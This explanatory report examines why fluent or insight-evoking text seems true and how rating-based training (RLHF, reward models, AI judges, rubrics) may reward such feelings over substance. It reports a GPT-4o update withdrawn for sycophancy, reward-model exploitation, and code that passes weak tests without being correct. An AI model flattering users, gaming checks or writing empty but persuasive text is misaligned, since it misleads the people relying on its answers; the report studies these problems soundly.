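# Text that feels insightful and text that is true: what happens when AI writing is optimised for human ratings

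## What it means for a text to seem profound, and how ratings shape AI writing

People judge whether a statement is true or deep partly by how it feels to read. A text can be easy to read, or give a sudden sense of having understood something, even when it is false or empty. Psychologists have studied these feelings for decades. They now matter to the developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because developers train the models partly on ratings of their answers. This training makes a model more likely to write the kind of text that earned high ratings. If raters go by these feelings, the training may reward them instead of substance. Researchers dispute some of the evidence on how much this happens in practice.

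*On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015) reports experiments on what people find profound. One sentence used in them was "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty", which a website produced by randomly stringing together words from the Twitter feed of Deepak Chopra, who wrote *Quantum Healing*. Another was "A wet person does not fear the rain", a motivational quotation that the researchers found online.

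Both sentences are easy to read and leave their point unstated. They differ in whether a reader can say what would make them false. Someone already soaked loses little by standing in the rain, and readers can extend that thought to people who have already suffered the loss they dreaded. Plenty of people who have lost a great deal are terrified of losing the rest, so a reader can dispute the saying. The sentence on beauty can't be disputed in this way, because nobody can say whose meaning is hidden, what it turns beauty into, or what would count against the claim.

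The sentence seems profound largely because it is grammatical. If the same words are shuffled into "Unparalleled transforms meaning beauty hidden abstract", a reader sees at once that it is rubbish. With the syntax intact, it looks like something a person wrote to communicate. Pennycook and colleagues call this sort of writing pseudo-profound bullshit because it implies meaning or truth without containing enough of either. They told participants that "profound" means having deep meaning and broad significance, and participants still rated the random sentences, on average, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. These ratings record how readers responded to the sentences, which is different from whether the sentences met that definition.

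### Five properties of a text

People who praise a piece of writing often conflate at least five qualities. A text is *easy to read* when readers can follow its words and grammar with little effort. Psychologists use a wider term, processing fluency, for how easy a statement feels to read, recognise or understand. A text *feels insightful* when readers feel they have learned something important from it, whether or not they have. We can call this feeling "felt insight". A text has a *definite meaning* when competent readers could agree on what would make it right or wrong, and it is *true* when things are as it describes them. It is *useful* when someone can decide, predict or make something better with it than without it.

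| Text | Easy to read | Feels insightful | Definite meaning | True | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Most people enjoy some sort of music." | yes | no | yes | yes | hardly |
| "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty." | yes | to many | no | no | no |
| "The heart produces all mental activity." | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you." | yes | yes | roughly | of nearly everyone | hardly |
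| "All guns are always loaded." | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| "Every continuous symmetry of a system's action has a corresponding conserved quantity." | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

The entries for felt insight are guesses about a typical reader, since a sentence that one person finds insightful may seem obvious to another. There is some evidence for the entry on the sentence about admiration, from a 1949 classroom demonstration that Pennycook and colleagues recount. The psychologist Bertram Forer gave students a personality test and, a week later, handed each of them what looked like an individual sketch. Every sketch contained the same thirteen vague statements from an astrology book, and no student accepted fewer than eight of them. Many of the statements may well have been true, but they applied to almost anybody, so students could not learn from them how they differed from their classmates.

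The line about guns is a safety rule. It is false as a description, but people who act as if it were true are less likely to shoot someone by accident.

The last row is a true and deep sentence that most people would find dull. It states a theorem that the mathematician Emmy Noether published in 1918. "Action" is a technical term for a quantity from which physicists derive the equations of motion. One consequence of the theorem is that energy stays constant because the laws of physics are the same today as they were yesterday. Readers may find the sentence exciting once they have this explanation, but without it many would probably rate the sentence about hidden meaning higher.

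Random buzzwords are an extreme case. A chatbot is more likely to write a sentence such as "Success depends on striking the right balance between competing priorities." The words are ordinary, but the advice can't be proved wrong, because any balance that leads to failure can be called the wrong one. This is empty text, which adds no claim that a reader could check, use or be wrong about. Empty text can be well written and run for several paragraphs.

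### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. This gives it knowledge and fluent prose, but its answers may still be unhelpful or misleading, so developers train it further. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure, known as RLHF, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

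1. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the language model learns to imitate them.
2. The model then writes several answers to the same prompt, and people choose the one they prefer. Comparing answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. The recorded choices are the preference data.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Often they take a language model and replace its final layer, so that it puts out a single score for a whole answer instead of a next word.
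4. The language model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

A choice between two answers conveys little about why it was made. In one record from PRISM, a public collection of such judgements, someone asked two models whether they knew who the president of South Africa was. One replied "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The person preferred the Ramaphosa answer, which was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, and the record doesn't show which of these features decided the choice. A reward model trained on thousands of such records learns to give higher scores to whatever features the winning answers tend to share.

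To get from choices to scores, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The predicted probability that people choose text A over text B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the difference is 1 and the function gives 0.73, so people should choose A about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 50 times in 100, and a difference of 3 gives about 95. Only the difference matters, so scores of 103 and 102 would also give 73. Training works in the opposite direction, finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If 73 people in 100 chose A, the best-fitting difference is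 the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1.

The formula has no term for truth or for felt insight. If 73 raters in 100 prefer a graceful answer with a mistake in it to a clumsy, correct one, the reward model should give the graceful answer the higher score. Truth can affect the scores only when raters know the facts or look them up, and choose accordingly. Sometimes they will; for example, many people would notice the wrong president. Whether the scores track truth or felt insight depends on what raters reward, which has to be tested by experiment. The scores also largely omit how strongly raters felt because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, a pairwise choice may hide the intensity of a preference.

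The reward model is imperfect, and hard training against it can produce answers that exploit its flaws. Developers therefore usually train the language model to maximise the score minus a penalty, which grows as the model's answers drift away from those it gave before this stage. In the solution that Liu and colleagues derive, the ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the model began by giving A and B from the pair above equally often and never gave anything else. With $\tau = 1$, the trained model gives A 73% of the time, which matches the raters. With $\tau = 0.25$, it gives A 98% of the time, although more than a quarter of the raters preferred B.

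Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation. It relies on the same formula, so a text's truth still affects the training only through the raters' choices.

### Who gives the ratings

Ratings come from paid annotators, users and other AI models. These sources work under different conditions, so a finding about one may not hold for another.

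Paid annotators work to a developer's instructions, and the developer can give them time to look things up. They remain part of the process, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of outside workers. Even with instructions, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive or easy to act on. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Position* to argue that annotators' answers are often not settled preferences. They accept the usual assumptions where one answer is plainly better, but doubt them where annotators must form a view on the spot about something abstract or unfamiliar. The choice of annotators can also matter a lot. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on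 harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. That figure concerns harm, but judging whether an essay is insightful seems to involve forming a view on the spot at least as much.

Users choose when to rate answers to their own questions, and they apply their own standards. A thumbs-up applies to a single answer, often with no alternative shown for comparison, and users who asked because they did not know the answer are badly placed to spot an error. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, for which it had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and validating their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several changes together probably weakened the main reward signal, and user feedback probably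 amplified the shift towards sycophancy. A shorter notice, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT unless they opt out, but does not specify whether that includes their ratings.

An AI judge is a language model that grades another model's output. Developers can use one to grade far more answers than they could pay people to read, but they risk passing on the judge's biases. Many now give the judge a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. The judge assesses each criterion, and the results are combined into one score, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) covers the use of rubrics in creative and long-form writing,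 where there is no answer key.

A model often writes the rubric too. In a medical example from *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), the source material reported no trials on preventing infection and gave no figure for the chance of prevention, so the honest response was to say that the material didn't answer the question. The rubric gave that response less credit than an unsupported inference.

### Rewards from checkers

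Much current training doesn't use ratings. When a program can check an answer, developers can use the result as the reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the main cases: software tests for code, proof assistants such as Lean for mathematics (Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows), database lookups for facts, and wins and losses for games. *What Broke & Why* (2026) says that a program that runs tests "can't be flattered the way a learned scorer can". This is true only when passing the tests means doing the job, because a model can still write incorrect code that passes a weak set of tests.

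A developer may train one model on both kinds of reward. OpenAI's considerations include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these considerations shape the resulting model, which could therefore be more rigorous in algebra, where a checker marked its work, than in essays, where a rater did.

Automatic checkers can assess only part of what people ask for. Lean can verify a proof but not the paragraph explaining why the theorem matters, and *What Broke & Why* accepts that such programs mostly cannot check open-ended helpfulness. Readers look for insight in explanations, advice and essays, and for most of these the reward still comes from a person's judgement or from a model that stands in for a person.

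## Why statements that are easy to process seem true

Things other than a statement's content, such as clear print and repetition, can make it easier to process. Readers usually notice this ease but not its source, so they may take it as a sign that the statement is true. Psychologists test this by varying how easy a claim is to process while keeping its meaning the same, then asking people whether it is true. The effect of repetition is well supported by these experiments. Some of the other effects are much smaller, and one famous claim about hard-to-read fonts has not held up.

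### Where the ease comes from

*Fluency, prediction and motivation* explains that researchers distinguish two kinds of processing fluency. Perceptual fluency is the ease of making out letters or sounds, and conceptual fluency is the ease of working out what they mean. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) traces perceptual fluency to features such as strong contrast between letters and background, legible handwriting and fonts, clear sound, and a familiar accent.

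Familiar wording also makes a claim easier to take in. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) discuss the saying "Opposites attract", which American students rate as more accurate than "People with divergent interests and personalities tend to be drawn to one another", though both make the same claim. People still consider the saying accurate even though some research on attraction contradicts it, as does the equally popular "Birds of a feather flock together".

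However, ease may not be why people believe a saying. The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth* points out that people might reason that the saying wouldn't have survived so long if it contained no truth. To rule this out, experimenters need to use statements that are new to participants, or control how familiar the statements are.

*Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* describes a hypothesis that a statement seems especially true when it is easier to process than expected, for example when one in clear print follows several in faint print. Webb, Laukkonen and colleagues suggest in *Moment of (Perceived) Truth* that the same sources of ease may contribute to a sudden feeling of insight.

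### Repetition

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked people to rate how certain they were that statements were true or false. The statements, on subjects such as politics, sports and the arts, were plausible but too obscure for most college students to know. Participants rated 60 statements in each of three sessions, held two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session, and the rest were new each time. Participants became more confident from session to session that the repeated statements were true, whether or not they were, while ratings of the other statements didn't change. Psychologists now call this the illusory truth effect.

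To compare such results across studies, researchers divide the difference between two average ratings by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread. The result is an effect size, usually written *d* or *g*. In 2010 Alice Dechêne and colleagues pooled 51 studies of repetition. The effect size was 0.39 when they compared ratings of the same statements before and after repetition, and about 0.5 when they compared repeated statements with new ones.

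Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, repeated the analysis with 182 studies and 31,184 participants and found an effect size of 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen truth rating of a repeated statement will be higher than one of a new statement about 60 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect.

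The figure of 0.37 already includes a correction for missing studies. Small studies that found no effect seem to be underrepresented in the literature, and 96% of the studies in an earlier review had reported a significant effect, a suspiciously high share for an effect of this size. Ye and colleagues had some concerns about 139 of their 182 studies, mostly because the researchers had not registered their plans in advance. The effect was not significantly different in the other 43, which suggests that it is real but modest.

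The effect of repetition depends a good deal on how participants first encounter a statement. When they judged whether each statement was true at that point, the later effect was only 0.10, and the confidence interval included zero. It was 0.42 when they did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting the statements were, and 0.47 when they simply read or heard them. When participants received a specific sign that a statement was false, such as a correction or an unreliable source, repetition made it seem slightly *less* true than a new statement. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. These averages come from different sets of studies, so they only roughly indicate what would happen if a single study varied one condition.

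Repetition had an average effect of 0.31 for opinions, meaningless sentences and other statements that nobody could verify. This was not significantly different from the effects for true and false statements, but only 12 of the 366 estimates were for unverifiable statements. Repetition also made statements seem truer when the second version kept the meaning but changed the wording. A chatbot that restates its point in different words might gain credibility in the same way, but the experiments used short, separate statements instead of long answers.

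Researchers disagree about why a statement seems truer to people who have already read a paraphrase of it. According to the fluency account, it seems truer because its meaning is easier to process the second time. According to referential theory, reading a statement strengthens the links in memory between the ideas it mentions, and a later statement seems true if it fits those links. If so, having read that Chile exports copper would do little to make the claim that Chile imports copper seem true, even though the two sentences differ by only one word. The two accounts are compatible, and repetition may well work in both ways.

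Rating a statement as more likely to be true in a laboratory is also a weaker commitment than believing it. Someone who changes their rating of a trivia statement from "possibly false" to "possibly true" might still never repeat it or act on it.

### When people know better

In 2015, Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repeating a statement made people believe it more even when they had the relevant knowledge. Psychologists had previously assumed that repetition only sways people who don't know the answer. In a 2019 study, Fazio's group reported an effect even for claims such as "The earth is a perfect square", but Ye and colleagues note that other researchers have found no reliable effect for extremely implausible statements.

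Fazio and colleagues also asked how knowledge and ease combine, and compared two models. In the knowledge-first model, people search their memory and go by ease only if they find nothing. In the fluency-first model, people who find a statement easy may call it true without consulting what they know. Suppose that $K$ is the probability that someone retrieves the relevant knowledge, $F$ the probability that ease leads them to answer "true", and $G$ the probability that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on. The probability that they call a false statement true is then

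$$\text{knowledge first: } (1-K)\,[F + (1-F)\,G]$$

$$\text{fluency first: } F + (1-F)(1-K)\,G$$

The models differ most for people who know the facts well. Take $K = 0.9$ and $G = 0.5$, and suppose that repetition raises $F$ from 0.1 to 0.2. The share of people fooled rises from 5.5% to 6% in the knowledge-first model, and from 14.5% to 24% in the fluency-first model.

The 2015 data fitted the fluency-first model better. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) argues that this comparison was unfair. The knowledge-first model contained more unknown quantities than the data could determine, and it assumed that people recognise a falsehood as readily as a truth. When the researchers changed both features, neither model fitted clearly better across seven earlier data sets.

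They then ran two experiments. In one, 198 people judged statements, and the effect of repetition was 0.37 for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for implausible ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well and the fluency-first model did not. In the other experiment, 126 students in Germany read either a helpful hint or an irrelevant fact before each statement. For example, the helpful hint before "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine" was that helicopters need fuel while gliders do not. The hints made people much more accurate but didn't measurably weaken the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better, although its predictions differed from the data by more than chance would explain. So knowledge seems to take priority more often than the 2015 analysis implied, but repetition can still slightly influence people who have the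 relevant knowledge.

### Legibility, rhyme and pictures

Repeating a statement makes it easier to process but also leaves a trace in memory, so repetition can't show what ease does by itself. Reber and Schwarz (1999) changed only the colour of the letters. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, 229 undergraduates judged 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in easy-to-read blue or red, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read on white. Students called the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly more often.

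The effect size was only about 0.13. By the same calculation as before, the more legible statement would seem truer about 54 times in 100. Several later studies of colour contrast have found an effect in the same direction, but legibility usually has less influence than repetition.

Rhyme may also make a saying seem truer. For *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), McGlone and Tofighbakhsh collected 30 rhyming aphorisms their participants didn't know, and wrote a version of each that didn't rhyme. People judged "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" to be a more accurate description of human behaviour than "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". The difference shrank when the researchers cautioned participants to distinguish a saying's poetic form from its content. This experiment is less well controlled than the one with colours, because synonyms rarely mean exactly the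 same thing. "Unmasks" implies exposing a pretence, which a reader may take as a stronger claim than "reveals".

Pictures have a less certain effect. A photograph of a city may make a claim about its population easier to imagine, even though it is no evidence for the claim. In the first experiment of *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, such pictures did not affect how true participants thought the statements were. Their judgments depended on whether the statement came from an expert, a layperson or an unknown source.

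If ease makes people accept a claim, difficulty might make them think harder about it. A well-known experiment seemed to confirm this, because its 40 participants did better on counterintuitive maths problems when the font was hard to read. In a typical problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined the original data with data from 16 replication attempts, for a total of more than 7,000 people. Those given the hard font took slightly longer but averaged 1.42 correct answers out of 3, compared with 1.43 for those given the easy font.

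Studies have also failed to support the claim that hard-to-read text helps people learn. *Recognition of Studied Words in Perceptual Disfluent Sans Forgetica Font* cites a meta-analysis of 25 articles, with 3,135 participants, in which hard-to-read text had no effect on recall (*d* = −0.01). In *Demotivated, but still attentive*, awkward fonts didn't affect how well people understood a text or how often their minds wandered, but made them less motivated to read it.

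### When ease is a reasonable cue

It is reasonable for people to use how easily they process a statement as a guide to whether it is true. The psychologists Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach argued in 2010 that if most of the statements a person hears are true, a familiar statement is more likely to be true than an unfamiliar one. For example, people who mention the capital of Chile nearly always say that it is Santiago, so the true statement becomes more familiar than any false one. A statement is also easier to process when it agrees with what the reader already knows, and that agreement is a sensible reason to trust it.

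On this view, people have learned from experience that statements that are easy to process tend to be true, so they should be able to learn the opposite. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) tried to teach participants to associate ease with falsehood. This was harder when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast, and participants who learned the association through colour contrast didn't apply it to repeated statements. Readers may therefore be slow to stop treating ease as a sign of truth when the writing around them changes.

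Some invented numbers show how much the cue depends on the supply of text. Suppose that someone reads 100 statements, of which 60 are true, and that 70% of the true statements and 40% of the false ones are fluent. That makes 42 fluent true statements and 16 fluent false ones. A fluent statement is then true with probability

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{fluent}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.7}{0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.42}{0.58} \approx 0.72$$

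When a statement is easy to process, the reader's confidence that it is true rises from 60% to 72%, which is a worthwhile gain for almost no effort. Now suppose that a writer polishes the false statements until 70% of them are fluent too. There are then 28 fluent falsehoods instead of 16, and the probability that a fluent statement is true falls to 42/70, or 60%. This is the same as the reader's starting confidence, so fluency no longer helps the reader tell true statements from false ones.

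| False statements that are fluent | Probability that a fluent statement is true | Probability that a clumsy statement is true |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| 70% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.54 | 0.82 |

In the last row, the writer has made the false statements easier to read than the true ones, as a swindler might, so the reader would do better to trust the statements that are harder to read.

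Polishing can do harm even if it affects only some of what a person reads. If only half of the reader's statements come from the writer in the middle row and the rest are unchanged, a fluent statement is true with probability 0.66. A reader used to the old conditions will still put the probability at 0.72, and can't detect the mistake from the experience of reading.

### Whether AI writing is easy to read

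If a language model writes smoothly, it could make false claims as easy to read as true ones. But many people complain that AI writing has recently become harder to follow. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) took up this complaint in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, counting grammatical features that earlier research links to slow or difficult reading. The examples below come from models in their study, but the plainer versions were written for this report.

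| Feature | A model's wording | A plainer version |
|---|---|---|
| A noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | put it in your calendar |
| A verb for living things with a lifeless subject | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail." | We keep coming back to the same point. |
| Stacked nouns | "a horror movie soundtrack generator" | something that writes soundtracks for horror movies |
| Related words far apart | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords." | You won't learn any chords while the guitar sits in the corner. |

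They also counted pairs of words that rarely or never occur together in ordinary text, and clauses that leave out an optional "that", such as "the job you hate". The study covered nine recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and two Chinese companies, along with five smaller ones. The models held conversations with a simulated user and wrote essays on topics set by American schools. The nine recent models also fixed software bugs and explained their work.

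All nine used rare word pairs more often than the human writers did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs for living things. In conversation, most also strung more nouns together, left out "that" more often and put related words further apart. The human texts are imperfect matches, however, because Clark and colleagues compared the conversations with film subtitles and the essays with good work by pupils in grades 6 to 12. Professional essayists, too, might use rarer word pairs than these pupils.

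In a second comparison, which avoids this problem, they translated each sentence into Japanese and back with a translation program. This roughly preserves the meaning but tends to replace unusual wording with common wording. If a feature becomes rarer in translation, the model had an ordinary alternative and didn't use it. Most of the difficult features did become rarer in the recent models' writing, especially in conversation and coding. The translation program alone can't explain this, because it changed the writing of the small Llama models far less. In Olmo, a family of open models, the change was small for the version trained only to predict text, larger for the one trained to follow instructions, and larger still for the one trained to reason. This points to the later stages of training as the cause.

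Clark and colleagues propose that the cause is training on mathematics and code, where an automatic checker rewards correct answers and nobody has to understand the wording. If the training also favours short answers, the model may learn to pack more into fewer words. To see whether this could happen, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Each description had a longer and a shorter correct wording, for example with and without an optional "that", and the researchers reduced the reward for longer outputs.

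People include the optional word "that" more often when the next words are hard to predict. The trained model left "that" out more than 98% of the time, even when the length penalty was light, unless the researchers also penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour. It also began to drop "that" from phrases such as "sure that", which had not come up in training. Of four unrelated constructions, the habit spread to only one, and only when there was no penalty for drift.

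The experiment shows that a reward for brevity can distort a model's grammar, but not that this happened to the large commercial models, whose training the researchers could not observe. Human ratings would probably not have this effect, because earlier work has found that training on them favours longer answers. The change isn't inevitable either, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features.

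No readers took part in the study, so the difficulty is an inference. Few people would stumble over "the job you hate", for example, which is supposedly a hard construction. Still, the study undermines the assumption that AI text is always easy to process. An answer can have clear print, tidy headings and faultless spelling, which help perceptual fluency, and still contain sentences that are hard to understand.

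This doesn't make ease a reliable cue to truth. In the example with 100 statements, ease is informative only because true statements are fluent more often than false ones. If a model wrote densely enough to make just half of each kind fluent, there would be 30 fluent truths and 20 fluent falsehoods, and the probability that a fluent statement is true would again be 0.60. Clark and colleagues did not compare the models' true statements with their false ones, so we can't tell from their results whether ease is still informative in AI writing.

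### Whether difficulty can pass for depth

In the experiments on legibility, statements that were hard to read seemed less true. Depth is a separate judgement, since a reader can find a passage deep without being sure that it is true. The anthropologist Dan Sperber has described a "guru effect", in which people take an admired author's obscurity as a sign of profundity. Silva and colleagues' experiments make this a little more plausible, because they show that what people infer from ease depends partly on what they have learned. A student whose most respected textbooks were all hard to read might well come to associate effort with importance. This is a guess, because participants in the experiments learned about truth and falsehood, not depth.

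Difficulty alone doesn't make a sentence seem deep, since Noether's theorem is difficult and people find it boring. The random sentences that Pennycook and colleagues used are easy to read and become difficult only when a reader tries to work out what they mean. Some of the models' habits could produce a similar mixture. For example, "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" is short and vivid, and a reader may find it insightful before asking what is wrong with the conversation.

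Hard-to-read print made people slower and less motivated without improving their reasoning, which suggests that dense prose may not make readers more careful either. Awkward grammar might work differently, because readers have to think about the meaning to get through it. Researchers could test this by showing people the same claims in dense and in plain wording and having them rate each for truth and for depth. Clark and colleagues already have thousands of suitable pairs in the models' sentences and their back-translations, although someone would first have to check that the translation program had kept the meaning.

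## The feeling of insight and the feeling of understanding

In an "Aha!" moment, the answer to a problem seems to arrive all at once, and it feels right. This feeling is much stronger than the ease of reading a clear sentence. On laboratory puzzles, answers that arrive this way are correct more often than other answers. However, people also have "Aha!" moments about wrong answers, and experimenters can induce them. People can also feel strongly that they understand an explanation when they understand very little.

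### What counts as an "Aha!"

Gestalt psychologists in the early twentieth century thought of insight as a sudden change in how someone sees a problem. Later researchers took the "Aha!" feeling as a sign of this change, and they usually detect it by asking people whether they had it. In *What about False Insights?*, Danek and Wiley (2017) showed 70 students short films of magic tricks and asked them to work out how the magician did each one. The instructions compared an "Aha!" to a light that comes on all at once instead of slowly getting brighter. After each solution, students marked how far they'd had an "Aha!" on a line from "no" to "yes", which was scored from 0 to 100.

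Other teams ask people to answer yes or no to whether they felt an insight. *Insight and the selection of ideas* (Laukkonen, Webb and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people squeezed a grip meter whenever they felt an insight. The harder they squeezed, the more likely their answer was to be correct.

Danek and Wiley also asked students about six feelings. Pleasure, suddenness and certainty each helped predict the "Aha!" score, for both right and wrong solutions. The link with certainty comes partly from the method, because the instructions told students that people having an "Aha!" are fairly confident of their solution.

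It is less clear that the feeling of insight marks a change in how someone sees a problem. Wiley and Miller (2026), in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, gave 377 students four puzzles, such as moving one matchstick to correct a sum in Roman numerals. Students felt it most when their first move was right. If the feeling came from abandoning a wrong approach, they should have felt it most when they started badly and then recovered. Wiley and Miller suggest that people infer an "Aha!" from several cues, including the pleasure of having an answer and how quickly it came.

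### How often the feeling is right

In 2016 Carola Salvi and colleagues gave people several kinds of timed puzzle. In one, people had to find a word that forms a compound with each of "crab", "pine" and "sauce" (the answer is "apple"). In another, they had to name the object in a scrambled picture. After each answer, they reported whether it had come by insight or by working through the problem. The first two rows of the table below show the accuracy rates given in a university news release by Otto, *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right*. The other rows come from *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving*, in which more than 400 people solved three sets of word puzzles, the first of the same kind as "crab, pine, sauce".

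| Puzzle | Correct when solved by insight | Correct when solved by analysis | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles (Salvi and colleagues) | 94% | 78% | 4.4 |
| Scrambled pictures (Salvi and colleagues) | 78% | 42% | 4.9 |
| Compound remote associates | 63% | 38% | 2.9 |
| TriBond | 38% | 19% | 2.6 |
| LocBond | 63% | 34% | 3.4 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The odds of being right are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 78% corresponds to odds of 78/22, or about 3.5. In these five comparisons, the odds were 2.6 to 4.9 times as high for answers that came by insight.

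This is a useful signal, but the chance that an insight is correct depends heavily on how hard the problem is. On TriBond, most insights were wrong. Suppose only 10% of answers to a hard question are right when they come without an "Aha!", and the feeling multiplies the odds of being right by four. An answer with an "Aha!" would then be right 31% of the time, though the person giving it might feel as certain as someone solving an easy anagram.

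Deadlines may also partly explain the advantage of insight. Salvi's participants had 15 or 16 seconds for each puzzle, and 72% of the answers they gave to picture puzzles in the last five seconds were wrong. Most of the late mistakes were answers that people said they had reached by analysis, though some of these were probably guesses. People might have done better if they had had time to finish their analysis.

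Danek and Wiley compared how strong students' "Aha!" feelings were for correct and incorrect solutions. The average score was 66.5 for correct solutions and 52.3 for incorrect ones. Students never learned whether they were right, so feedback can't explain the difference. But 417 of the 1,124 incorrect solutions scored higher than the average correct one. If about half of the 654 correct solutions also scored above that average, then more than half of the solutions with such high scores were wrong.

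Webb and colleagues raise a doubt about the whole body of research. Psychologists chose many of the standard puzzles because people tend to feel an insight when they solve them correctly, so we should expect the feeling to go with correct answers. *Insight Is Not in the Problem* partly answers this objection, because it found that the "Aha!" also went with accuracy on ordinary analytic problems.

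### The Eureka heuristic

*The Eureka Heuristic*, by Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen, argues that people often can't check their ideas because they don't know where the ideas came from, which may be why the feeling of insight is useful to them. In a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, people had to tie together two ropes that hung too far apart for them to reach both at once. When they were about to give up, Maier set one rope swinging as if by accident. Many of them soon thought of tying an object to a rope and swinging it, but they said the idea had simply dawned on them.

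According to Laukkonen and colleagues, people solve such problems by unconsciously combining what they know. When an idea surfaces, the strength of the "Aha!" partly reflects how well the idea fits what they know, and people take a strong feeling as a sign of a good idea. Relying on the feeling would save time. This account would also explain why puzzle solutions that come with the feeling are usually correct, since most people's knowledge of common words is accurate.

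The same account predicts that people whose beliefs are wrong will find false ideas insightful, because the feeling of insight measures how well an idea fits with what a person believes. Laukkonen and colleagues use the term "insight fallacy" for concluding that an idea must be true only because it came with an "Aha!".

Sascha Topolinski and Rolf Reber proposed a simpler explanation in 2010. They argued that a solution suddenly makes a difficult problem easy to process, and that this jump in fluency produces both the pleasure and the sense of truth. Laukkonen and colleagues object that fluency does not explain the relief people report, or why some insights are so much stronger than others. Clear print is also easy to process, but it does not produce the strong emotion that some insights do. The mathematician Andrew Wiles, for example, was close to tears when he recalled how he completed his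 proof of Fermat's last theorem.

One weakness of the Eureka heuristic is that researchers can explain any false insight afterwards by supposing that the person's unconscious knowledge was faulty. They have no separate measure of how well an idea fits with that knowledge. To test the theory, they have to change what people have in mind, or produce the feeling of insight by other means, and then see whether people's judgments change as predicted.

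### Insights that make a statement seem truer

Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020), in *The dark side of Eureka*, tried to produce the feeling of insight with anagrams. They gave 300 people statements with one scrambled word, such as "The Cocos Islands are part of idnionsea", which is false because the islands belong to Australia. According to *Eureka moments have a "dark side"* (Warren, 2019), each person saw 26 statements, half of them false, and had 20 seconds to unscramble the word before the answer appeared. They then rated how true the statement was and reported whether they had felt an "Aha!" while working on the anagram.

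People solved about 60% of the anagrams and had an "Aha!" on 39% of trials. They rated statements, including false ones, as truer when they had solved the anagram. The effect was largest when they also had an "Aha!" (effect size 0.63). By the rough conversion used earlier for repetition, the statement with the "Aha!" would seem truer about 67 times in 100.

Unscrambling "Indonesia" gives no evidence about who governs the Cocos Islands, so people seem to have mistaken a feeling about the word for a feeling about the claim. But the experimenters didn't control who had an "Aha!". Someone who vaguely remembers that the islands are near Indonesia may unscramble the word more quickly and also find the statement more believable, so that memory could explain both the "Aha!" and the rating.

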